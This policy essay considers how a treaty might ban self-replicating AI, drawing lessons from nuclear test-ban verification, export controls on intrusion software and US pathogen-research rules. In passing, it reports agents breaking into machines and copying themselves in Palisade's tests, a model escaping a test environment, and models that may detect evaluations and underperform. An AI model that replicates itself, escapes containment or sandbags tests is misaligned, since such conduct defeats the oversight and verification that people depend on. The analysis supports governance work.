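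The treaty's monitoring organisation had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. Its head said both were far below 500 tonnes of TNT, the size at which its network can determine a cause with confidence. SpaceWar reports that China called the accusations "outright lies". *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Russia also denies testing.

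The dispute remained unresolved in October 2026, when the Arms Control Association described the seismic data as inconclusive. On-site inspections might help, but the treaty allows them only after it enters into force. The suspicion has weakened the voluntary halt to testing. President Donald Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would resume tests "on an equal basis" with China and Russia, though it was unclear at first whether he meant nuclear explosions.

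Governments have started to look for better evidence. On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026) explains in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the explosion imitated a decoupled test. A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* that Washington was pressing for the US and China to visit each other's nuclear sites, much as American and Soviet scientists had done in 1988.

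The AI red lines proposed since 2024 forbid an ability without stating a level, which is the same gap as in the comprehensive treaty. The nearest counterpart to a self-sustaining chain reaction is the point at which each copy makes one more on average. A ban based on this point would not need to state a percentage, but it would still have to specify a test environment, because the point differs between networks.

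The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that governments could begin with a limit of 10 kilotons, which experts were confident they could monitor, and lower it as monitoring improved. An AI treaty could also start with a high L and lower it once institutes had more experience with the test. However, AI systems are becoming more capable every few months, so each reduction would outlaw more products that people already used.

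### What outsiders can measure

Seismic waves from a nuclear explosion cross borders, so American analysts could estimate Soviet yields for years without Soviet permission. A model on a private server produces no comparable signal, so a foreign government needs access to the model to measure how well it can replicate. If a state refuses access, outsiders cannot make even a poor estimate.

An explosion also has a single true yield, even when estimates of it differ. A model's score, however, depends on the harness and elicitation used in the test, so two governments could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model was over the limit.

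Large nuclear tests are hard to hide. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that no method of evading a seismic network was credible for explosions above 10 kilotons, far below the 150-kiloton limit. Greater capability does not similarly make an AI system harder to hide, and may make it better at recognising a test and underperforming.

A developer can also run the official test in private and learn roughly what score to expect, whereas a Soviet official could not know in advance how American readings would vary. False declarations are harder to detect in AI too. If a state declared a planned yield of 30 kilotons to avoid an inspection and then set off 160, foreign seismometers would expose it, but no outside instrument would reveal that a developer had understated its forecast for a model.

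AI inspectors could repeat a disputed test on stored weights, even years later and with a better harness, whereas a nuclear explosion happens only once. But for these repeat tests, a developer would have to hand over a copy of the weights or keep one under seal.

Access to AI systems would also reveal more than access to nuclear tests. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that radiochemical analysis measures yield most accurately but may expose sensitive details of a weapon's design. The 1990 protocol instead let inspectors measure the shock wave from a neighbouring hole. A thorough replication test has no such substitute, because inspectors need to use the model's weights. Governments might accept this only if the tests took place on the developer's own machines, where inspectors could control the test but not copy the weights.

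## Intrusion software rules and the effect on agent research

A ban on self-replicating AI would apply to students, small companies and hobbyists as well as large laboratories. Some would probably abandon lawful work because they could not tell whether the ban covered it. The best-documented example of this effect comes from computer security. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that coordinate their export controls, added products connected with "intrusion software" to its control list. The entry called only for export licences, yet the United States took eight years to write a rule it was willing to apply.

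### Defining software by what it does

Human rights groups had pushed for the control because governments were using commercial spyware, such as FinFisher, to watch activists. The definition is based on function. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) sets out, intrusion software is software "specially designed" or modified to avoid detection or to defeat a device's protections. It must also do at least one of two things:

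- extract data from a device, or change data on it
- change the normal path of a program so that it runs instructions from outside

The definition leaves out debuggers, reverse engineering tools and copy-protection software. The control applied to products for creating, delivering or controlling intrusion software, and to the know-how for developing it, but not to intrusion software itself.

Defenders need the same functions as attackers. A researcher who finds a flaw usually writes an exploit, a small program that uses the flaw, to prove the danger is real. Many exploits do what the second item describes. According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, Symantec, FireEye and other security firms objected that their own products also hook into a system and modify its code. The definition was also too narrow. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) point out in *Updating the Wassenaar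 Debate Once Again* that attackers can exploit many flaws without running any outside instructions.

The drafters seem to have intended a narrower rule. Slides in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Changes made to the lists 2012-2016* cite commercial police spyware and penetration testing software, which simulates attacks on a network to find its weaknesses, as examples of controlled items. They list open-source penetration tools and bug bounty reports, in which outsiders tell a company about flaws for a reward, as uncontrolled. Researchers could not have learned this from the definition alone.

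### From the 2015 draft to the 2021 rule

In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls on civilian technology, published a draft rule that would have required an export licence for every destination except Canada. The draft explicitly covered penetration testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". The bureau would by default have denied licences for products that supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. Much security research involves looking for such flaws.

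The Commerce Department received almost 300 comments on the draft. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters said that the entries were too broad, that licensing would burden legitimate business, and that the control on know-how could cripple research. The department withdrew the draft in July 2015. According to Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018), Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told the industry in a 2016 letter that the United States would not implement the 2013 controls and would try to have them deleted.

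The other members did not agree to delete them, but in December 2017 the arrangement published three changes. The control on products now referred to "command and control", which describes spyware operators better than researchers. A second change exempted basic software updates. The third exempted know-how exchanged for vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw to those who can fix it) or for responding to an attack. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who took part in the talks, said researchers doing this work would no longer have to worry about needing a licence, according to CyberScoop. Ruohonen and Kimppa were less confident, because an exploit could still meet the definition in other circumstances.

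The US rule of October 2021 took effect on 7 March 2022, after a delay (Mohawk Global, *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March*, 2022). It lets people export the listed items to most destinations without a licence, unless they know or have "reason to know" that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's authorisation. The rule also restricts exports to certain countries and to some government buyers. The United States thus kept a list based on function but made the need for a licence depend partly on expected use.

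### Work that people gave up

Pwn2Own is a contest in which researchers break into phones and browsers. Its main sponsor in 2015 was Hewlett-Packard's (HP's) Zero Day Initiative, which bought the flaws and immediately passed them to the products' makers. HP pulled out of that November's mobile contest in Japan. Jewel Timpe, a manager there, told Threatpost that HP had found no clear and quick way to license transfers in real time. HP reportedly spent more than $1 million on legal advice, although Timpe would not confirm the figure. The organiser, Dragos Ruiu, called the withdrawal the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording in his post *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)* (2015), and said the contest would go on.

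HP had sponsored the sister contest in Vancouver that spring and planned to do so again. Canada and Japan had agreed to the same definition, but Timpe and Ruiu found Canada's version of the rules much clearer. How a country ran its licensing therefore seems to have mattered more to HP than the definition. The Zero Day Initiative was back in Tokyo by October 2017, offering more than $500,000 in prizes (Childs, 2017, *Welcome to Mobile Pwn2Own 2017*). That was before the arrangement published its amendments, so the new exemptions cannot explain the return.

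Grant Willcox, a student at Northumbria University in England, left several exploits out of his 2015 dissertation. The exploits bypassed EMET, a free Microsoft tool that blocks common attacks. According to The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015), Willcox blamed both the Wassenaar Arrangement and the university's ethics board, which thought publication too risky. He believed he needed a licence even to show the exploits to experts abroad, but Threatpost notes that releasing them as open source would not have violated the arrangement. The ethics board might well have stopped him even without export controls.

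The French company VUPEN, which sold exploits to governments, also changed its behaviour, announcing that it would sell only to approved agencies in approved countries, Just Security reported. The control was meant to restrict sales in this way, so the change does not count as chilling. VUPEN later said it was leaving France for Singapore, which does not belong to the arrangement.

Most of the other harm was only predicted. In October 2014, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues warned in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software ... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* of extensive damage to research and defensive software. Many later warnings concerned the US draft, which never took effect. A blog post, *Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security* (2015), argued that governments could discourage research without using their new power. This is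 plausible but hard to check, because people rarely announce that they have dropped an idea.

A survey gives some idea of how common this is. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, analysed answers from 110 people who look for security flaws:

| Experience | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Had feared legal action over their research | 49% |
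| Agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a target | over 38% |
| Had changed or dropped a project out of fear | about 26% |
| Had received a legal threat | 22% |
| Had been a defendant in court | just under 2% |

One respondent had left a flaw undisclosed for a decade. The survey covered legal risk in general, including copyright, hacking and contract law, and did not isolate the effect of Wassenaar. The researchers invited 1,369 people, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. Xiao and Sellars (2025) write in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* that the long-standing legal risks are now better understood and in some respects considerably improved.

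### A purpose test for hacking tools

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001 instead defines the offence by purpose. Its Article 6, in the edition published by the Council of Europe (2025), requires states to make it a crime to produce or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access, if the person intends that someone use it for such an offence. The article imposes no liability where the purpose is not criminal, such as authorised testing or protection of a computer system. A penetration tester with a client's permission can therefore cite either the tool's main purpose or their own as a defence.

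Germany implemented the convention in August 2007 through a new section of its criminal code, 202c, which refers to a program's purpose but has no explicit exemption for authorised testing. According to SecurityFocus' *German anti-hacker law* (2007), security researcher Stefan Esser removed all the exploit code from the website of his project on flaws in the programming language PHP. Dark Reading's *Hacking Germany's New Computer Crime Law* reports that Thierry Zoller, an engineer, removed a Bluetooth hacking tool he had written. The same article quotes a complaint that the law doesn't actually consider what a program is for. Numerous security companies announced that they would leave the country.

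Rasch (2009) observed in *German hacker-tool law snares...no-one* that nobody had faced prosecution under the section nearly two years later. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint against it but said that courts must interpret it in line with the constitution, according to Kerner's *Hackerparagraph § 202c StGB // Reality Check*. In August 2026 the German Informatics Society (Gesellschaft für Informatik, 2026) still objected that German computer crime law criminalises people who find flaws, whatever their motives. Its objection covers both the tool offence and the separate offence of unauthorised access.

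The purpose test clearly left many German researchers unsure. Whether Article 6 would have done so is less clear, because Germany omitted the article's most reassuring sentence. Belgium, Malta, the Netherlands and Portugal have since passed explicit protections for security research, according to *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research*. Surveying researchers in those four countries and in Germany would be a good way to find out how much an explicit exemption helps.

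Researchers could tell when an exploit performed a function listed in the Wassenaar definition, but they were unsure about licences and exceptions. Their worry about the German law was that a prosecutor might not believe their account of what a tool was for.

### The agent work each wording would touch

No ban on AI self-replication exists, so no one has directly measured how one would affect research. The security cases are the nearest evidence, but applying them to AI is an inference.

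The table lists four common kinds of agent work that overlap with replication. Its entries are based on a purpose clause that forbids training aimed at replication and a threshold clause that uses a test like Palisade's, in which an agent breaks into a machine and sets up a working model there.

| Work | Role in replication | Purpose wording | Threshold wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying servers | Installing and starting the copy | Low risk, unless training rewards the agent for installing its own model | High risk, because this skill largely determines the score |
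| Managing cloud accounts | Obtaining computing power | Low risk if a customer supplies the account; higher if training rewards opening new ones without approval | Low risk on a test that supplies the target, higher on one where the agent must find or rent a machine |
| Recovering from failure | Repairing failed transfers and keeping a copy alive | Higher risk if training rewards restarting after a person has stopped the agent | High risk, because persistence helps at every step |
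| Launching sub-agents | Starting more instances of the same model | High risk, because the developer does want the model to start copies | Low risk, because starting an instance on an approved server is only a small part of the test |

A purpose clause could affect work on sub-agents that a threshold clause would not. Many agents divide a large task among sub-agents, which are further instances of the same model. These usually share one set of weights on the developer's servers, so no new copy leaves the developer's control. But if demand rises and the agent starts another server and loads a copy of the weights onto it, it has obtained computing power and set up a working copy of itself. The developer trained it to do so, and the training records would prove it. A purpose clause should exempt copies that run only on machines whose owners have agreed to host them and can shut them down.

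A threshold clause would worry a different group, university researchers, who seldom train the strongest models but often write harnesses for them. If the ban treats the model and harness as one system, a student who adds a better way of retrying failed commands to an open-weight model could produce a forbidden system without knowing it. The student would have to run a replication test to find out, even if the project was about booking travel. A free, automatic test would reduce this burden, but developers could also use it to stay just below the limit.

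Drafters might also try to control harnesses separately, following Wassenaar. A control on any software "specially designed to let an AI system start a model on another machine" would cover deployment tools that cloud companies use every day. Limiting it to software for directing copies on machines without their owners' permission would be closer to the 2017 fix. Drafters should also avoid the problem Willcox faced. Under the export rule, he could publish an exploit but apparently could not send it privately to a foreign expert. A similar rule for AI would encourage researchers to publish a dangerous harness instead of showing it privately to colleagues abroad.

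Under a control modelled on Article 6, a harness would be illegal only if its maker designed or adapted it primarily for unauthorised replication. Ordinary versions of all four kinds of work in the table would be lawful. The control would not cover general-purpose harnesses like those in Palisade's experiments, which already allow some models to replicate.

A recent export order suggests that AI companies, too, may stop more than a rule requires. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It may have had no quick way to determine customers' nationalities. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to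 Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel for the Commerce Department to treat an AI model as an export-controlled item and access to one as an export. The case involves a sudden order to one company rather than abandoned research, but a replication ban could also require developers to sort users or systems faster than they can.

### Exemptions for safety research

Safety researchers would need different exemptions under the two wordings. A purpose clause would cover researchers who train a replicator to study it. There are probably few such projects, and their staff would know that the clause covers them. A threshold clause would cover any strong general agent, including one that a team uses to study honesty or bias and has never asked to copy itself. Its exemption would therefore have to be much wider, which would make it harder to stop ordinary product development from passing as safety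 research.

An exemption could depend on a licence, a sealed facility, prior notice or the size of the model.

| Condition | Main advantage | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for a named laboratory | An official examines the plan before work starts | A government licenses its own secret programme, or favours large companies |
| Sealed facility | Limits the harm if the experiment succeeds | A laboratory keeps a hidden connection, or moves the weights out later |
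| Prior notice | Work can start quickly | A developer files vague notices, or so many that nobody reads them |
| Small model | Anyone can check the size | A developer splits the work among several small models, or compresses a large one |

Licences are the slowest of these. Agent researchers change their systems constantly, so they would face HP's difficulty at Pwn2Own every day. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated in 2015 that an export application took 58 minutes to prepare. If every new version of an agent needed one, a team that made 250 versions a year would spend about 240 hours on applications, not counting the wait for answers. A licence for a whole project would avoid most of this work.

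Licences also favour people with institutions behind them. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues had security researchers ask companies for permission to test their products. Academics got permission in 13 of 33 cases and independent researchers in 2 of 20. An inspectorate might be fairer than a company protecting its reputation, but it would also be tempted to trust familiar names. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* describes how the US government later waived its licence requirement for access to Mythos 5 for entities listed in an annex to a letter, which did not help researchers outside those organisations.

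A sealed facility addresses the danger more directly. It would suit research like Palisade's and Anthropic's, where an agent needs only a few target machines. However, the isolation has to withstand the system inside. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, so inspectors should test the isolation before a laboratory trains anything that might replicate. Researchers also can't use a facility with no outside connection to learn how a replicator would fare on the real internet, which is one of the main open questions.

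Model size is the weakest basis for an exemption. In Palisade's experiments, Qwen3.6-27B set up working copies of itself more often than Qwen3.5-122B, which has more than four times as many parameters. The smallest models are also the ones that could run on household devices. A size limit might still help decide how much security a facility needs, because small models are easier to steal.

Having researchers notify officials in advance and work in a sealed facility seems best for most studies. This would let work continue while officials examined it, unlike the general pauses that governments have imposed on some pathogen research.

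> **Research notice (illustration)** A laboratory may train and run a replicating system on machines with no outside connection if it notifies the inspectorate ten days in advance. The notice shall describe the experiment, the model and the machines, and give the date by which the laboratory will delete the system. The inspectorate may object, inspect the machines or request records at any time.

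The right to request records has a precedent in the 2021 export rule, which lets US officials ask for information about exchanges covered by the exemption for vulnerability disclosure. The right would deter some false notices, because a company that called its product a safety experiment would have to produce an experimental plan and results. A state that wanted to hide a military programme could still write convincing plans, so inspectors would need to visit some laboratories and check that copies had been deleted. They could never be certain that no copy remained, since a small model fits on a memory stick.

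Independent researchers may have no isolated machines of their own. The inspectorate could lend them space in an existing facility and publish the waiting times. It should also give binding written answers to questions about borderline projects within a few days. Willcox asked the British tax authority about his exploits, and it referred him to another department without telling him whether he could share them.

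## Pathogen research rules and the test of what could be anticipated

A ban could also cover work that experts would reasonably expect to produce the ability to replicate, whatever the work's aim. This foreseeability wording can apply before the finished system exists. The United States has used versions of it since 2014 for gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that may make pathogens more transmissible or more harmful. The US rules mostly set conditions for federal funding and are not arms control, so applying their wording to an AI ban is an inference.

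### Five wordings since 2014

Two papers on H5N1 bird flu intensified the controversy over such experiments in 2012. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused new funding for some of them (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause covered projects that "may be reasonably anticipated to confer" traits on influenza, SARS or MERS viruses that would make them more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. A researcher who only wanted to understand a virus could therefore lose funding if the work was likely to make the virus more dangerous.

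The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* nevertheless described the pause to lawmakers as applying where "the intent of the research" was to enhance a virus. Under that description, the same researcher would have kept the funding. An AI treaty would need to define foreseeability explicitly, because even careful readers can mistake it for purpose.

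The operative words have changed four times since:

| Year | Operative words | What brings work under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | "may be reasonably anticipated to confer" | Expected result |
| 2017 | "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" | Expected result |
| 2024 | "reasonably anticipated to result, or does result" | Expected or actual result |
| 2025 | "could result in significant societal consequences" | Possible result |
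| 2026 | "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" | Aim, actual result or expected result |

The 2017 rule replaced the pause with a review by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The department's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) applied to any pathogen, but only if the enhanced version was likely to spread widely among people and make many of them seriously ill. It exempted surveillance and vaccine development.

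The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defined an outcome as reasonably anticipated if people with relevant expertise would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". They did not need to be confident that it would happen, but the definition excluded outcomes they considered "technically possible, but highly unlikely". The policy also required researchers who came across a result that nobody had anticipated to stop and notify the funding agency.

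That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement and suspended funding in the meantime. The order defined dangerous research partly by what it "could" lead to. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* noted that it was unclear whether the earlier distinctions between kinds of research would survive.

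The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, if the work could seriously harm society. Work that "could potentially" have such an outcome needs an independent review first. The policy reuses the 2024 definition of a non-trivial likelihood to explain "potential" but does not define "substantial", so researchers cannot tell exactly how high the risk must be for work to be banned rather than reviewed.

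### Too many projects and too few

The 2014 pause affected 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Ten of them later received exceptions, as Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports. The government expected to have a new policy within a year, but the pause lasted more than three years.

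Critics then complained that the 2017 review caught too few experiments. Reason (2025) reports that the HHS panel reviewed only a handful and allowed almost all of them. The low number doesn't show that the rule failed, since few experiments may have met the definition. Reason's better evidence is that the panel never reviewed US-funded work on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which Reason thinks it should have. Experiments without federal funding could also escape the rules. Boston University said that one of its disputed studies had no federal funding, according to *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

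In 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, drew the opposite complaints when it suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them, and says that an NIH letter flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. The 2024 policy had left the tuberculosis bacterium off its main list of regulated agents. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) notes that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the suspended work was on antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen.

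The number of affected projects thus depended heavily on how likely a dangerous result had to be, and "non-trivial likelihood" could mean a 1% chance or a 10% chance. Suppose a regulator has 200 proposals, each with a 2% chance of a dangerous result (invented figures). A 1% threshold would require review of all 200, while a 10% threshold would require review of none, even though about four would produce dangerous results.

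Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the 2024 policy an A minus because it was clearer than the earlier guidance. He was less sure about its successor. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes him as saying that it could be implemented in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research.

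NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says flagged projects will stay paused until NIH has its own rules for applying the policy. Huxiu reported in September that 40 projects were still paused. The policy gave agencies until mid-October to set up the review body and until mid-November to publish guidance.

### The mousepox experiment

In 2001 Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Canberra published the best-known example of an unintended result. Plagues of mice damage Australian crops, and the team wanted to use a modified mousepox virus to make mice infertile. The virus carried a protein from the coat of mouse eggs, so that a infected mouse's immune system would attack her eggs. To strengthen the antibody response, the researchers also gave the virus a gene for an immune signalling molecule.

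The molecule suppressed the part of the immune response that kills infected cells. The virus killed mice of a strain that normally survives mousepox, as well as many that had recently been vaccinated. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and the result suggested that a similar change might make smallpox more dangerous.

A purpose clause would not have covered this experiment, because the researchers were trying to develop a contraceptive. A threshold clause based on how deadly a virus is would have covered it, but only once the virus existed. A foreseeability clause might have covered it. Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs argued later in 2001 that the result could have been predicted. Earlier research had shown that the molecule weakens the cell-killing response, which mice need to survive mousepox.

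Their argument is persuasive for the deaths of resistant mice, since the test requires only a non-trivial likelihood. It is less clear that experts would have predicted the deaths of vaccinated mice. Müllbacher and Lobigs also already knew the outcome, and hindsight makes almost any result look more predictable. An advance review would have caught the danger only if someone had asked about virulence and the panel had included an immunologist who knew the earlier work.

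Most of the US rules would have missed the experiment because it fell outside their scope. The 2014 pause covered three other kinds of virus, and the 2017 framework applied only to potential human pandemics. The 2024 policy included "increase the virulence of a pathogen" among the outcomes it covered, but mousepox was not on its list of agents. The 2026 policy covers agents that harm animals and counts dangerous information as a possible harm, so it would probably apply to a similar proposal today. A foreseeability clause can therefore miss an experiment with an easily predicted result if the rule's scope is too narrow.

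### A clause for AI replication

An AI version could combine an expected result with a duty to act on an unexpected one, much as the 2024 policy did.

> **Foreseeability wording (illustration)** No party shall allow a developer to start or continue training an AI system that is reasonably anticipated to score above level L on the replication evaluation in Annex A, unless the inspectorate has approved the training. A score above L is reasonably anticipated if independent experts would put its likelihood at 10% or more, given the evidence the developer had or could have obtained at reasonable cost. A developer who discovers an unanticipated score above L shall stop training and report it within 24 hours.

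The 10% figure is invented, but the clause needs some figure to avoid the uncertainty over "non-trivial" and "substantial". The clause still depends on L and the test in the annex, so disputes about harnesses and elicitation remain. But it lets developers find out whether they need permission before they create a system that breaks the rule.

Three kinds of evidence could make a result foreseeable. Scores from the developer's earlier models show where a new one is likely to start. Partial successes can give early warning, as they did in Palisade's runs. Results from similar systems matter most for a new company with no earlier models.

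The third kind is the trend across checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Suppose that checkpoints at a quarter and a half of the planned computation score 4% and 10% on the replication test, and that L is 25% (all invented figures). Percentages cannot keep rising by the same factor, so forecasters often use odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds here rise from 0.042 to 0.111, a factor of about 2.67. If the last doubling of computation has the same effect, the final odds are

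0.111 × 2.67 ≈ 0.296

which is a success rate of about 23%.

That is below the 25% limit, but the forecast could easily be wrong. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and a typical error changes the odds by a factor of 1.65, the model has about a 40% chance of finishing above the limit, so the developer needs approval. With errors of this size, any forecast above about 15% would require it. The clause thus creates a safety margin between about 15% and the 25% limit, and this margin widens when forecasts are less reliable.

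However, foreseeability wording can end up covering almost everything. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in most of Palisade's runs, so experts would expect nearly any stronger general agent to do the same. With L at 25%, every leading developer would need approval for its next model, so the clause would work as a licensing system. Small models would eventually need approval too if Zhou and Freeman's forecast for them is right. A higher L would delay this, but more work becomes foreseeable as forecasting improves and more results become public.

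The burden on agent research would then depend on the exemptions. A list of examples hosted by Texas Tech University places basic studies of viruses outside the stricter category of the 2024 pathogen policy, along with work on antiviral drugs that is not reasonably expected to produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen. An AI annex could similarly list projects that need no forecast, such as training a small model to book travel or fixing security flaws without adding new skills. Without such a list, a cautious official could treat all training in server administration as potential replication work, much as NIH suspended research on tuberculosis.

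### A developer who avoids looking

A developer can cancel its replication tests, save no checkpoints and tell staff not to write down what they suspect. Such wilful ignorance often protects the developer under a purpose clause.

It works less well under the illustrative clause, which counts evidence the developer "could have obtained at reasonable cost". Several hundred runs of Palisade's test on an open-weight model cost a few thousand dollars, so a company that spends millions on training would struggle to argue that this cost is unreasonable. If the developer skipped the test, the inspectorate could estimate the likely score from similar systems and resolve any doubt against the developer.

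Some developers will look for the capability but do it badly. They might test with a weak harness, or try several forecasting methods and report only the lowest result. The annex could prescribe a default method and require developers to explain any departure from it. Developers should also deposit each forecast with the inspectorate before training continues, so that nobody can rewrite it afterwards.

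The 2026 US policy requires researchers to attest in writing whether their work might fall under it. The review body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. If it audited 25% at random, a laboratory that filed four false negative answers would have a 68% chance of at least one audit. Far fewer organisations train large AI models than apply for biology grants, so an AI inspectorate could probably check every negative forecast for a large training run. It could not check every forecast for the many small projects that modify open-weight models, and its audits would miss anyone who never files a forecast.

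The US policy also allows penalties for researchers who fail "to recognize and report unanticipated" dangerous results. They can lose their current funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. This discourages wilful ignorance, but it may also punish an honest researcher who did not understand a surprising result. An AI treaty should punish failure to run a required test more severely than failure to understand a result, because an inspector can verify whether a test was run.

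### A model that improves abruptly

Suppose instead that a careful developer's checkpoints score 2%, 2% and 3%, and that the final stage of training raises the score to 60%. Independent experts who saw the first three scores would probably have put the chance of exceeding 25% well below one in ten. The developer has not breached the clause, provided it stops and reports the result within a day.

Unlike a plain threshold clause, foreseeability wording does not penalize this developer and gives it a reason to report the unexpected capability. But it offers no more protection from the dangerous model, which exists under either wording.

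Sudden improvements also become foreseeable once they are common. If one in 20 comparable training runs has jumped past the limit without warning, the likelihood is about 5%, and a developer with reassuring checkpoints can continue without approval. If one in eight has, the likelihood is above 10%, and everyone running comparable training needs approval, whatever their own checkpoints show. The inspectorate should therefore keep a public count of these jumps. Jumps at other companies are evidence about a developer's own models, though developers would object to having to wait because of them.

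A panel that meets after an accident will tend to overestimate how predictable it was, as with mousepox. It should judge the developer by the deposited forecast, the scores available when the forecast was deposited and the tests the rules required. If the panel could use later discoveries, developers would have to guard against anything that might look obvious in hindsight, and many would drop lawful projects.

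### Who decides, when and with what appeal

US policy has repeatedly changed who judges what an experiment could be anticipated to produce. During the 2014 pause, NIH managers asked an internal committee whether experiments by EcoHealth Alliance, a research non-profit, and its partners in China were covered. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports, from released emails, that the committee let the experiments proceed. The group campaigns against such research, but the case does show that part of the agency funding the work also decided whether the pause applied to it.

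The White House's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) tried to reduce this conflict by encouraging agencies to place oversight in offices that do not report to the head of the unit proposing the funding. The HHS framework created a separate review group, but the group saw only proposals that the funding agency had already judged likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. If a lenient agency referred few proposals, even a strict review group would have little effect.

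In 2025 senior NIH officials overruled specialists at the agency's infectious disease institute, who had listed projects that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research and then removed those they thought did not qualify. An NIH post reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* calls that assessment inappropriate and says the principal deputy director ordered staff to submit the full list for a pause. NIH may have read the executive order correctly, since the order covered potential cases, but expert judgement did not determine which projects stopped.

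Under the 2026 policy, the researcher makes the first assessment, a committee at the institution reviews it, and one independent body advises the funding agency. The body should normally take no more than 90 days. It must name its members and report publicly each year. The policy provides no appeal for a researcher whose project is rejected.

Ninety days is too long for AI, since Claude models improved sharply on Palisade's test in about that time. The inspectorate could instead approve a training plan in advance, with agreed scores at which the developer must pause. A small panel could then decide within a week whether a paused run may continue. Its members should come from outside the developer's country and have no stake in a competitor. Such people may be hard to find, because most people with the necessary skills work or have worked for AI companies.

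> **Appeal (illustration)** The inspectorate shall give written reasons for each decision. The developer or any party may appeal within seven days to a second panel, which shall decide within fourteen days. Training above the agreed pause score shall not resume during an appeal.

Both the developer and other states can appeal, because the two US complaints call for different remedies. A developer can challenge a panel that treats ordinary agent work as replication research, and another state can challenge one that is too lenient with a powerful company. The second panel could dismiss weak appeals within a day so that rivals can't use them to delay a competitor.

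The inspectorate could also check its own judgement, which US pathogen reviewers cannot easily do. If a panel gives each of 50 training runs a 10% chance of exceeding L, about five should exceed it. If 15 do, the panel is underestimating the danger, and if none do, it is probably holding up too much harmless work. This check works only if the inspectorate lets most of the runs finish under supervision and tests the final models, because it cannot find out whether a run it stopped would have exceeded L.
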